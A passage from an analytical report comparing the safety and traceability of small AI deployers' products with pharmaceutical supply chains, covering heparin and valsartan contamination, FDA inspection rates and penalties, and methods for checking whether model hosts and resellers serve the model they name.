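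Several studies have checked whether these products disclose what user data they collect. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 "Actions", which let a GPT exchange data with an outside service. Nearly half collected at least five items of data, and several collected sensitive data, such as passwords, that OpenAI explicitly prohibits collecting. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected.

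Results are better when studies check only whether a privacy policy exists. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found working links to policies for 92 of 109 web domains (84%) that GPTs used for outside services. One of the broken links was a placeholder that its creator had never filled in. Ogundoyin and colleagues could open a policy for only 73 of 170 medical GPTs with Actions. The studies counted different things in different years, so they do not show a trend. They suggest that a rule requiring a link will produce many links, including some to policies that leave out most of what the product collects.

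OpenAI had banned GPTs devoted to romantic relationships from its GPT Store, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search there for "girlfriend" still returned several companion chatbots. The result shows that some creators had ignored the rule and that violations were easy to find. This was a single search in the store's early months, so it doesn't show how common such products are today.

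### Large firms fail too

A test of seven well-known chatbots provides a rough large-firm baseline for judging small firms' failure rates. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports that a non-profit group asked the chatbots about voting logistics before the American midterm elections. In October 2026, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

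Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. If Anthropic is right, small deployers' products may lack the same safeguards, because they are built on the same kind of interface. A tutoring firm that tried Claude on the website and then built its app through the API might wrongly assume that the app had the same protections.

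The 14% cannot be compared with the 27% for toys, because a wrong date for voter registration and an unsafe suggestion to a child are different failures, and the testers chose their questions differently. But the elections test shows that a large safety staff is not enough to keep a product reliable on a subject everybody knew would come up.

Even careful instructions from a deployer can fail. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested nine models as chatbots for organisations with their own rules, using requests to which more than one rule applied. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might be required to explain a drug's common side effects but forbidden to advise anyone to stop taking it. If a customer asks whether her dizziness is normal and whether she should skip tomorrow's pill, the answer must follow both rules. The models made errors on 33.1% of requests involving more than one rule, and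 did much better when each rule came up alone. When they made errors, they usually either included forbidden content along with the required content or withheld both.

A two-person firm could therefore write sensible rules, test them one at a time and conclude that its product works. A large firm can make the same mistake, but it can more easily afford to test combinations of rules. Going from 10 rules to 30 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 435.

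### Why the toy tests cannot give a failure rate for small firms

Testers rarely choose products at random. A consumer group with money for only a few toys will naturally buy popular ones or ones with worrying advertisements. Suppose a market has 1,000 apps, and 60 of the 200 with worrying advertisements are unsafe, as are 40 of the other 800. Testers who buy 20 apps with worrying advertisements should expect six to fail, a rate of 30%, although only 10% of all the apps are unsafe.

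Choosing popular products causes a different error. Common Sense Media picked toys that were popular at the time, and these may come from better-funded firms than little-known toys do, so its 27% could be too low for AI toys in general. But it could also be too high, because the testers pressed the toys on difficult subjects.

The tests also repeatedly cover the same few toys. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* describes a December 2025 test of five toys, including Miko 3, Alilo's bunny and a FoloToy sunflower. Across that test, PIRG's two annual tests and one by Common Sense Media, at most 14 different toys were tested a total of 19 times. A coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone in November 2026, according to Daily Voice. Murray and colleagues report over 1,500 AI toy companies in China.

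Even if PIRG had chosen its seven toys for 2026 at random, two serious failures among them would be consistent with a true rate of serious failure anywhere from 4% to 71%.

Testing also changes the market. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). By early December Amazon was removing many other AI toys and planning stricter checks on new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). Kumma improved after PIRG had made it notorious. Toymakers that have never appeared in a report have had no such pressure, so the tested toys may now be safer than the untested ones.

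Nobody can correct these errors by drawing a proper sample of deployers, because there is no register of them. App store listings come closest, but they leave out chatbots on ordinary websites and products sold directly to schools or clinics. Even a complete list of products would not show how many people work at each firm.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of small and large deployers would start with a list of products in one field, such as tutoring apps for children under 12. Researchers would record each firm's size and draw products at random from both small and large firms. They would open ordinary customer accounts and run the same scripts several times on every product. Some scripts would have to continue for an hour or for several weeks. People who did not know which firm made each product would then grade the answers.

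The sample would have to be much larger than in any of the toy tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% failure rate at large firms and a 20% rate at small ones, researchers would need about 200 products from each group. There may not be 200 large firms that make tutoring apps, so researchers would probably have to combine several fields and compare firms within each.

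A survey could cover what remote testing misses, such as how often staff read conversations, who handles complaints and whether anyone tests a new model before it goes live. The replies would also show how staffing varies with firm size, but staffing is a poor measure of safety, because the founder of a two-person firm with no safety officer may read every conversation and a large company's safety officer may never have opened its tutoring app. The survey would be much more useful if the same firms' products were also tested remotely.

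*Do No Harm?* comes closest to this design. Ogundoyin and colleagues sampled both popular and obscure products from a list of thousands and used the same measures throughout. If their middle group represents everything between the two extremes, about 48% of all the medical GPTs on their list would exceed the threshold for a likely violation, close to the 49.8% in their sample. Sampling popular GPTs heavily therefore did little to distort the total. But they ranked products by use rather than by firm size, so their results cannot show whether small firms are less careful than large ones.

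To separate a deployer's own work from what it inherits, researchers would also have to test the underlying model by itself. Let $p_{\text{model}}$ be the share of harmful answers when they send the scripts straight to the model, and $p_{\text{app}}$ the share when they use the finished product. The deployer's contribution is then

$$a = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{app}}}{p_{\text{model}}}$$

If the model alone gives 10 harmful answers per 1,000 and the app built on it gives four, the deployer has removed 60% of them. On this measure, a firm that weakened the model's refusals by fine-tuning it could have a negative score. Small firms' products might be worse only because the firms choose cheaper models, in which case better models would help more than rules for deployers. If small firms also removed a smaller share of harmful answers, better models would close only part of the gap. Researchers can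 make this calculation only if they know which model a product uses, and the makers of two of the three toys that PIRG managed to test in 2025 had not made that clear.

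## What buyers and regulators cannot see in the supply chain

Parents often cannot find out which model an AI toy uses, just as patients often cannot find out which plant made a pill. This makes both products less safe because nobody can trace a fault to the supplier responsible.

Suppose 20 plants make the same tablet. Tablets from 19 of them harm one patient in 1,000, and tablets from the other, a dirty plant, harm one in 100. Sorting the patients by plant would reveal the tenfold difference. A hospital that doesn't know which plant made each tablet would see only the overall rate, 1.45 patients in 1,000 instead of 1, and could easily put the increase down to chance. The dirty plant keeps its customers, and the careful ones can't charge more. If someone does discover the problem, the options are to recall everybody's tablets or wait until somebody works out which ones are bad.

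### Heparin, 2007 to 2008

Heparin keeps blood from clotting during surgery and kidney dialysis, and manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. Small workshops in China turned the intestines into crude heparin, traders pooled the output of many workshops, and a plant in Changzhou purified it. The plant's American part-owner, Scientific Protein Laboratories, supplied the ingredient to Baxter, whose finished vials made up about half the heparin sold in the United States in 2007.

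Someone along this chain added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate to the heparin, probably before it reached the Changzhou plant. The substance does not occur in nature, but chemists can make it cheaply from animal cartilage, and it resembles heparin closely enough to slow clotting. Pig disease had made heparin scarce and expensive, so anyone who stretched the supply could make money.

The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting. The contaminant also slowed clotting, so adulterated batches passed. The FDA had approved the Changzhou plant as a supplier without visiting it, because FDA staff confused it with another plant that had a similar name.

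In November 2007, children on dialysis at a hospital in St. Louis began to have sudden allergic reactions. Federal investigators joined the case in January 2008 and found that affected dialysis centres had used Baxter's heparin. Baxter recalled nine lots that month and most of its remaining heparin at the end of February, once it was clear that another manufacturer could supply the country. In March, chemists identified the contaminant using methods that reveal a molecule's structure regardless of its effect on blood. Regulators elsewhere then looked for it and found it in 11 countries, in heparin from 12 Chinese companies.

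The FDA received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, though it could not show that heparin had caused each one. Nobody has established who added the contaminant. The vials could be identified and removed from sale because they carried Baxter's name, but American inspectors did not get full access to the traders and workshops further up the supply chain.

### Valsartan, 2018

The contamination of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, was an accident. In 2011 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient for many brands of tablet, approved a new process to raise yield and lower costs. The process used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can break down into dimethylamine. At a later step, workers added sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover chemical. In acid, nitrite reacts with dimethylamine to form NDMA, which probably causes cancer in people.

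Routine tests covered the impurities that chemists expected, and nobody at Huahai had predicted NDMA. The tablets worked, so patients and doctors had no reason to complain. In June 2018 one of Huahai's customers found an unexplained peak in a test for leftover solvents, and further analysis showed that it was NDMA. European and American recalls began in July.

The FDA measured between 0.3 and 17 micrograms of NDMA in affected valsartan tablets, against an acceptable daily intake of 0.096 micrograms. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer. No hospital could have noticed so small an increase, so only a chemist could have found the fault. Patients given contaminated heparin, by contrast, fell ill within minutes, which let doctors trace the pattern back to a product.

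Identifying the tablets to recall was difficult because Huahai had supplied its ingredient to several tablet makers, and other companies had repackaged their tablets under new names. The FDA published lists of affected and unaffected products and revised them repeatedly as companies worked out where their ingredients had come from. Chemists who now knew what to look for found similar impurities in other makers' valsartan and in related drugs.

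### Why American patients cannot find the plant

A patient often cannot tell from the bottle where a pill was made. The label often names a distributor or repackager and gives no factory address. Even the manufacturer's name would not be enough, because one company may run several plants with very different records.

The patient might next try the FDA, which knows where every approved drug is made. As ProPublica reported in October 2025, the agency publishes one list of factory addresses without drug names and another of drug names without addresses, with no easy way to connect them. It also publishes inspection reports on foreign plants, but for decades it has blacked out the drug names. An inspection report might describe bacteria in a sterile area without revealing which injection the plant makes there.

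The FDA says it withholds these details because federal law protects confidential commercial information. Former officials told ProPublica that agency lawyers had read the law broadly because they feared lawsuits from drug makers. When ProPublica sued for the internal list of drugs and factories, the FDA released much of it but withheld more than 6,000 addresses of contract manufacturers. In 2023 the agency also stopped releasing complaints that linked particular injuries and deaths to drug quality.

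Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for many years, defended some of this secrecy. She favoured releasing drug names but doubted that the public could interpret an inspection report, and she thought policing thousands of companies' labels was not worth the effort. She has a point about patients, because a mouldy dryer does not prove that a particular bottle of pills is bad, and a frightened patient may stop taking a medicine that works.

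Hospitals and pharmacies can make better use of the information, but they don't have it either. When Hurricane Maria approached Puerto Rico in 2017, Erin Fox, a pharmacist at the University of Utah Hospital, tried to find out which drugs came from the island's dozens of factories so she could order from other suppliers, but the FDA would not release a list. About 40 drugs were at risk of shortage after the storm.

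*Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025) summarises an investigation which found that over 12 years the FDA had let in more than 150 drugs or ingredients from factories it had banned, to prevent shortages, and had not warned the public. The agency may have been right that a shortage would do more harm. But if hospitals had known, they could have tested the drugs or bought from someone else, and the banned factories would have lost some business to those that had kept their equipment clean.

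### What regulators do not know about ingredients

Regulators can't see the whole chain either. The FDA finds drug factories mainly through registration and uses those registrations to decide which factories to inspect. According to the FDA's proposed rule *Drug Establishment Registration and Drug Listing Requirements* (July 2026), many foreign factories that sell only to other foreign factories have never registered, even when their products end up in American medicine. If an unregistered factory sells an active ingredient to a tablet maker in another country, the FDA may see only the tablet maker.

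Congress had amended the law to require these plants to register, and the proposed rule would update the FDA's regulations to match. The FDA estimates that the rule would cost roughly $580,000 a year, which is tiny for an industry of this size. Michael Davis, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said in the agency's announcement that when an ingredient reaches an American patient, the FDA "should be able to trace exactly where it ...".

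Registration would show which plants exist but not how much each one makes. *FDA's Role in the Medical Product Supply*, a report for Congress, explains that the CARES Act, passed during the pandemic, expanded reporting so that regulators could measure the volume of drugs and active ingredients made for the American market. FDA Law Blog's *Drug Amount Reporting* reports that the FDA has publicly identified over 7,700 companies that have not complied. That count probably overstates the gap in reporting, because some of those companies had also failed to confirm that their product listings were current and may no longer make anything.

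Reported volumes can help regulators spot unsafe ingredients as well as shortages. Suppose tablet makers report buying 120 tonnes of an ingredient in a year, but all the known ingredient plants report making only 80. Either the other 40 tonnes came from a plant the regulator doesn't know about, or somebody diluted the ingredient. Comparing volumes might have raised questions about heparin, which is made from pig intestines. In 2007 China had fewer healthy pigs, but supplies of the drug continued. The comparison works only if nearly every company reports, since otherwise the gap may just be due to missing reports.

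### Testing whether a host runs the model it names

A host of an open-weight model can make a change much like Huahai's. To save money, it can quantize the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. The answers still look normal, and the customer may never learn of the change. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how an outsider could detect the change without the host's help.

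The method needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. For an open-weight model, a tester can download the developer's published parameters and run them. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Choose some prompts. One set had 25, each asking the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about 10 answers to each prompt from the host's endpoint (the address where customers send requests for a particular model) and 10 from the reference copy. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two honest copies will give different answers.
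3. Measure how far apart the two collections are.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

For the third step, Gao and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt position by position and counted the matches. Let $k_{PP}$ be the average similarity of two reference answers, $k_{QQ}$ that of two answers from the host, and $k_{PQ}$ that of one answer from each. The distance is

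$$D = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

If the two copies are the same, an answer from the host resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and $D$ is close to zero. If two reference answers match at 12% of positions, two host answers match at 18%, and a host answer matches a reference answer at 11%, then $D$ is $0.12 + 0.18 - 2 \times 0.11 = 0.08$.

The tester can check whether 0.08 is large by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups and measuring the distance between the groups. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what distances chance produces. If only four of the random splits give 0.08 or more, chance alone would produce a distance that large about 0.4% of the time, and the tester can reasonably conclude that the host is running something different.

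Gao and colleagues' test detected deliberate changes to models a median of 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's Llama. They compared each endpoint with the model at two common levels of precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, while Microsoft's Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, but the team shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

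A failed test shows that a host's answers differ from the original model's, but it does not show that they are worse or more dangerous. The distance between the two sets of answers correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy on a programming test. Some distances were very large, with Perplexity's version of one small Llama model about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers.

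### What later audits add

All four of those Llama models are now old, and any of the hosts may have changed its software since, so the 2024 audit's figure of 11 out of 31 may no longer hold. Later studies show that endpoints still differ, but none has repeated the audit on the same hosts.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosts of the same open-weight model using late-2025 records from AI Ping, their own company's service for comparing and choosing hosts. The hosts differed in speed, in how much text they could take in at once, and in how they reported errors. Their list prices varied less, so a buyer could learn little from price. The study did not test whether the hosts were running the model they named or gave equally good answers.

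Even these differences can affect safety. If the tutoring app's standing instructions give a pupil's age as ten, and a host silently cuts off the oldest part of a long conversation, the model no longer receives that information. The firm could have tested its app thoroughly with another host and never seen this happen.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared the quality of answers from 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy on a mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points (the abstract gives 12.5). The competition has only 30 questions, so the gap amounts to about three of them, and the best and worst of 19 endpoints would differ somewhat by luck alone. But the six endpoints running the model at lower precision scored nine points below the other 13 on average, which is harder to attribute to luck. Simple tests of general knowledge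 showed no gap, so a buyer who relied on them would miss the difference.

*Token Arena* presents this as a way to detect undisclosed quantization. But the low-precision endpoints it lists had "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8" (a low-precision number format) in their names, so their hosts had disclosed something. An engineer would know what FP8 means, but the founder of a tutoring company might reasonably take "Turbo" to mean the same model running faster.

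The most serious discrepancies come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and audited 24 endpoints at three of the most popular. To identify each model, they asked it specially chosen questions and found the known model with the most similar answers, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model poorly.

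Zhang and colleagues tested fingerprinting on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time, while Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of substitutes. With a 3% false-positive rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce about one false positive, not 11.

The identity of the substitutes is less certain. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but it scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly do so well. The resellers may have been running another model missing from the database, or the match may have been wrong.

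An endpoint can also have the right fingerprint and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before answering, which would save money. The three results were nearly identical, so the resellers may have shared a supplier. Higher-priced endpoints were no more accurate relative to the official service, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest effect.

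Most deployers don't buy from such sellers, though a small firm looking for the cheapest access to a famous model is the kind of customer they attract. Fifteen of the 17 services in the study belonged to individuals who disclosed little about themselves, and four had closed by the time it came out. The results are best read as a measure of what sellers will do when customers can neither check the product nor find the seller afterwards.

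### A coding model with an unnamed base

Established companies also sometimes fail to disclose a model's origin. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning in its announcement that it was built on another company's model. A user soon found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi and done a lot of further training, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had permission to use the model.

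Nobody showed that the omission harmed a customer. Customers could not have inferred Composer 2's behavior from Kimi's safety results, since further training can weaken a model's refusals. But a customer who knew that Kimi was the base model could have tested Composer 2 for Kimi's published weaknesses. Cursor, unlike a stuffed rocket that talks to five-year-olds, also has many technically skilled users who look closely at its software.

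Outsiders may be able to guess which base model a product uses from its answers, even when the seller doesn't name it. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, those from the same family were usually closer to each other than to models of similar size from other developers. Heavy further training would make this resemblance harder to detect.

### Why one good test is not enough

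Testing a hosted model by sampling its outputs is easier than analysing pills, but the result goes out of date sooner because the host can replace the model overnight or run a cheaper version only when demand is high.

Suppose a host switches to a quantized model 10% of the time, at unpredictable hours, and a customer tests it once a day for a month. Each test catches an altered model 77.4% of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 5% of the time. An honest host would fail 1.5 of the 30 tests on average:

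$$30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$$

The host that switches would fail about 3.7:

$$30 \times (0.1 \times 0.774 + 0.9 \times 0.05) \approx 3.7$$

After a month of tests, the customer would often still not know which kind of host it was using. A year of daily tests would usually be enough to tell and would cost only a few hundred dollars, but a two-person firm would have to remember to run them. It would make more sense for one organisation to run the tests and publish the results for every customer, provided that hosts could not recognise its account.

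Closed models are harder to check because only the developer has the reference copy. A customer can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, or today's answers with last month's. If the developer's service has changed, the second comparison will show the change but not the reason for it.

### Lists, signatures and scores

The simplest remedy is a component list. For the tutoring app, it would name the model and its exact version, the host, the numerical precision, any filters and the date of the last change. Software companies already keep similar lists of the code in their products. If one version of a model turned out to have a dangerous fault, schools could search the lists for every affected app the same day, without the weeks of revisions that followed the valsartan recall. The firm would already know most of the entries but would have to get the rest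 from its host.

Such a list can lose its most useful entry, as happened with drug labels. In 2025 the FDA asked Congress to require labels to give the name, address and unique facility code of the manufacturer and of the companies that made the active ingredient. A code helps because names are unreliable, as the confusion over the Changzhou plant showed. Roy (2026), in *A Clear Watering Down*, reports that senators removed the code from the resulting bill, the Clear Labels Act, before it went to the full Senate in September 2026. They also gave companies five years to comply, up from as little as one in the original bill. People familiar with the discussions said senators worried about higher drug prices and about revealing where vital medicines are made.

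Journalists have built part of the list. ProPublica's *Rx Inspector* combines several FDA databases with addresses obtained through the lawsuit. Patients can enter a drug and the company on its label to see the factory and its inspection history, if the records can be matched. Some entries may be out of date because companies merge or move production.

A list also depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. Whoever adulterated the heparin would not have listed the contaminant. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some sellers of AI access now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, and these are also only claims. Cryptography can make some claims checkable. A developer can compute a short code, called a hash, from a model's file and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. Changing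 a single parameter changes the hash, so the check would expose a tampered copy.

This protects a firm that runs its own model but not one that rents, because a host could keep the signed file and answer with a cheaper model. Some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which would let a willing host with suitable hardware prove which model it was running. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer would be stronger, but Gao and colleagues noted that in 2022 one took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model. No signature would have caught the resellers' weak version of Gemini if they were running the real model on poor settings, so buyers also need to check how a model behaves.

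Disclosure indices work through publicity, since a low score can embarrass a company that sells to governments and banks. The best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores large developers out of 100 on what they publish about their data, their models and how customers use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, when the researchers also made the criteria stricter. The index measures openness rather than safety, and it covers only about a dozen developers, so the tutoring firm, its host and any reseller between them would not appear in it.

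## How far inspection can reach

A government inspector can enter a drug plant, read the original records and question the staff, so inspection can catch faults that don't show up in labels or tests on finished pills. But it deters firms from cutting corners only if inspectors come often enough and failing an inspection costs more than cutting corners saved.

### How often the FDA visits a plant

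In fiscal 2025 the FDA made 1,248 drug quality inspections, 702 in the United States and 546 abroad. It listed 5,953 sites that make drugs for the American market, so at that pace it would inspect each site about once every 4.8 years on average.

The interval between inspections depends on which sites and visits one counts. The list includes 1,704 sites that make medical gases such as oxygen, nearly all of them American. European regulators did 61 inspections that the FDA accepts in place of its own.

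| Sites | Inspections in a year | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,953 | 1,248 | 4.8 |
| All 5,953 | 1,309, with the European ones | 4.5 |
| 4,249, without gas makers | 1,248 | 3.4 |
| 1,677 American sites, without gas makers | 702 | 2.4 |
| 2,578 foreign sites | 546 | 4.7 |
| All 5,953 | 972, the total for fiscal 2024 | 6.1 |

The rows that exclude gas makers are based on the assumption that inspectors visited none of them. If inspectors did visit some, plants that make pills and injections waited longer for an inspection than shown in the table. Some inspections were return visits to plants with known problems, so inspectors probably saw fewer than 1,248 different sites.

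The FDA ranks plants by risk and visits the riskiest first, so few plants wait exactly the average time. If it chose at random, each plant would have a 21% chance of a visit in any year, and about 31% of plants would go five years without one.

The pandemic left a longer backlog of inspections. The Associated Press counted about 2,000 drug plants that had not had a routine FDA inspection since before the pandemic (Perrone and Forster, 2024, *Thousands of drug plants have gone uninspected by the FDA since 2019*). That was 42% of the 4,700 registered plants that the FDA had inspected before May 2019. Most of the 2,000 were in the US, but more than 340 were in India and China. Under the FDA's own guidelines, a plant that goes five years without an inspection is a significant risk.

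The count of "overdue" plants includes some that inspectors had been inside, because it leaves out visits for new drug approvals and continuing investigations. It also leaves out plants that had registered since the pandemic and were still waiting for a first visit. The FDA has carried out more than 1,200 inspections since the count, so the backlog may be smaller today.

Inspectors also can't visit a plant they don't know about. Perrone and Forster describe an outbreak in which contaminated eye drops from an Indian factory infected more than 80 Americans, killing four. The factory had never registered with the FDA. No register of AI deployers exists, so a regulator would have to find them before it could calculate an inspection interval like those above.

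### Why the FDA cannot simply hire more inspectors

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the share of vacant posts in the FDA's main pool of drug inspectors rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. The pool has about 230 posts. From October 2021 to June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into the pool and lost the same number.

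Most of those who left (61%) moved to other jobs at the FDA, which often paid the same but involved less travel. One inspector spent 41 hours getting to a plant in China. Inspectors can also earn far more in industry. A retired inspector who made just over $100,000 in his last year at the agency told Perrone and Forster that former colleagues can easily earn more than $250,000 there.

New inspectors need long training before they can replace those who leave. The FDA aims to have them inspecting American plants alone within 18 months, but they usually need two to three years before they can inspect foreign plants alone. In June 2024, 36% of the pool could not yet do so. Experienced inspectors train the new ones, so a burst of hiring may reduce the number of inspections at first. Posts abroad are the hardest to fill. Seven of nine in China and four of seven in India were vacant.

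In 2025 the Trump administration cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. The administration said it had spared inspectors. But one inspector told ProPublica that the agency had laid off nearly 70 people who arranged inspectors' travel, budgets and translators, and had brought back only about a third. Inspectors said their work had slowed. The health department replied that the cuts had not affected inspections.

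The annual totals partly support each side. Inspections rose by 28% in fiscal 2025, but the year was half over when the layoffs came, and nearly all of the increase was in the United States. Foreign inspections, which need the most travel planning, rose from 540 to 546. According to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, the FDA had not published the details of its staff changes by December 2025. In March 2026, the FDA told GAO that it was filling vacancies and looking for ways to reduce the burden on each inspector.

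### What an inspector can find

The FDA gives the plant one of three grades after each inspection. In fiscal 2025, 22% of inspections found nothing that called for action, 60% found problems the agency left the plant to correct voluntarily, and 18% found problems serious enough for official action. The grades are based on what an inspector saw over a few days, and a plant that knows the date in advance can prepare.

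The FDA usually inspects American drug plants without warning but gives foreign plants notice. It announced nearly 90% of its foreign inspections in fiscal 2023, according to Perrone and Forster, typically giving companies up to 12 weeks' notice. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) pointed out that inspectors abroad may also depend on the plant for an interpreter. The FDA planned a trial of independent interpreters in China, but said in July 2025 that it could not start it without more resources.

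The FDA tried surprise visits in India in 2014 and 2015. Eban (2019), a journalist who investigated the generic drug industry, describes the first of them, at a plant owned by the Indian company Ranbaxy. The FDA official in charge suspected that news of a Monday inspection had leaked, so he moved it to Sunday. The inspectors found dozens of workers backdating records for the inspection they expected the next day, and a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge. At another plant, inspectors found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that didn't exist.

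Under the programme, the share of Indian inspections that ended in the worst grade rose by almost 60%. The rise fits Eban's account of plants staging their inspections, but the programme had no comparison group, and inspectors may have visited plants that looked more suspicious than those they had visited before. The FDA ended the programme in July 2015 without giving a reason.

The FDA began a better test in March 2022, planning to compare about 250 unannounced inspections in India and China with about 250 announced ones. GAO reported that by May 2024 the FDA had started 110 of the unannounced inspections and expected the trial to take several more years. In May 2025, the FDA said it would make more surprise visits abroad anyway.

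Surprise visits use more staff. In the trial, the FDA sends two inspectors on each one for safety, whereas most earlier foreign inspections needed only one. With the same number of inspectors, that might halve the number of visits. Each visit would then have to catch twice as many offenders to keep the risk of being caught the same, so a 60% increase in offenders caught per visit would not be enough. However, a plant that never knows when inspectors will come has to keep its records accurate every day, and a count of bad grades doesn't measure that benefit.

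Some surprise visits are wasted too. In the first phase in India, inspectors found one plant out of business and another that said it was not ready. The problem is worse in food. GAO found that nearly a third of the domestic inspections the FDA counted towards a legal target from 2018 to 2023 were only attempts, for example because the site was closed that day.

The choice of inspector also matters. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* describes a study of 4,767 inspections of medical device plants over seven years. Inspection results predicted a plant's later recalls well only when the inspector had never visited before. Inspectors may become less observant or more trusting on later visits. Sending a new inspector each time should help, though this is harder for an agency with few experienced inspectors.

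### What happens after the inspector leaves

Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, shock, and renewal*, studied years of FDA inspection records for drug plants and found that many plants gradually stopped following their own quality procedures. FDA inspections halted this decline. The speed of the decline varied widely between plants, and mergers seemed to make the decline worse.

In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand attributes the problem to complacency among people who repeat the same steps every day. This can happen without dishonesty or pressure on prices. At the tutoring firm, the person who reads a sample of conversations every Friday might find nothing for three months and start skipping weeks.

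The pandemic lengthened the gaps between FDA inspections of drug plants. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports an analysis led by the economist Emily Cuddy, which found that plants complied less the longer they had gone without an inspection. The share of inspections that ended in the worst grade was 14% in the United States and 9% abroad in 2019, and both figures had doubled by 2021. The doubling is weak evidence that compliance fell, because the FDA was concentrating on suspect plants. Those it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a record of problems as those it did not.

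If inspections mainly work by reminding people to follow procedures, their frequency matters more than the size of the penalty. With a visit every 4.8 years, a plant's staff would have several years to become careless between inspections. A firm that deliberately cuts corners is different because it can weigh the savings against the risk of being caught.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let $s$ be what a firm saves in a year by cutting corners, $p$ the chance of an inspection that year, $d$ the chance that an inspector who comes will detect the problem, and $F$ the penalty. A firm that cares only about money will follow the rules if

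$$p\,d\,F > s, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{s}{p\,d}$$

Suppose cutting corners saves $50,000 a year, the chance of inspection is 0.21, as in fiscal 2025, and inspectors detect the problem half the time. The penalty must then exceed

$$\frac{50{,}000}{0.21 \times 0.5} \approx \$476{,}000$$

The firm has a 10.5% chance of being caught each year, so on average it can cut corners for about nine and a half years before that happens. It saves about $476,000 in that time, so a penalty smaller than that would leave it better off than an honest firm. If advance notice let the firm hide the problem from four inspections out of five, the chance of an inspection finding it, $d$, would be 0.2, and the penalty would have to be about $1.2 million.

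The main penalty for a drug company is usually lost business. The FDA can ban a foreign plant's products from the American market, and a bad grade can also block new products. The FDA reviewed nearly 10,000 applications from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a plant, and by May 2026 it had turned back 12% of them because of concerns about the plant. More than half of the applications it turned back involved a plant that already had the worst grade or was at risk of getting it.

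Losing sales hurts a firm less when its profit margin is low. A plant that sells $10 million of drugs a year to the United States at a 5% margin would lose $500,000 in profit from a one-year ban, just enough to deter it in the example above. At a 2% margin it would lose only $200,000. The actual losses would be larger, since the plant would still have to pay wages and rent. Still, by lowering margins, price competition can weaken this deterrent, just as it weakens the fear of losing customers.

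### When a bad plant is hard to replace

The threat of a ban also fails if the regulator can't accept the consequences of carrying it out. In 2022 FDA inspectors found what they called a "cascade of failure" at an Intas plant in India, where an employee had poured acid into a bin to destroy testing records. The plant made cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug for more than half a dozen cancers. According to Perrone and Forster, the FDA sent a warning letter and blocked some of the company's exports but tried to maintain the supply of cisplatin. Intas then shut the plant abruptly, and in 2023 hospitals across the United States ran short of the drug.

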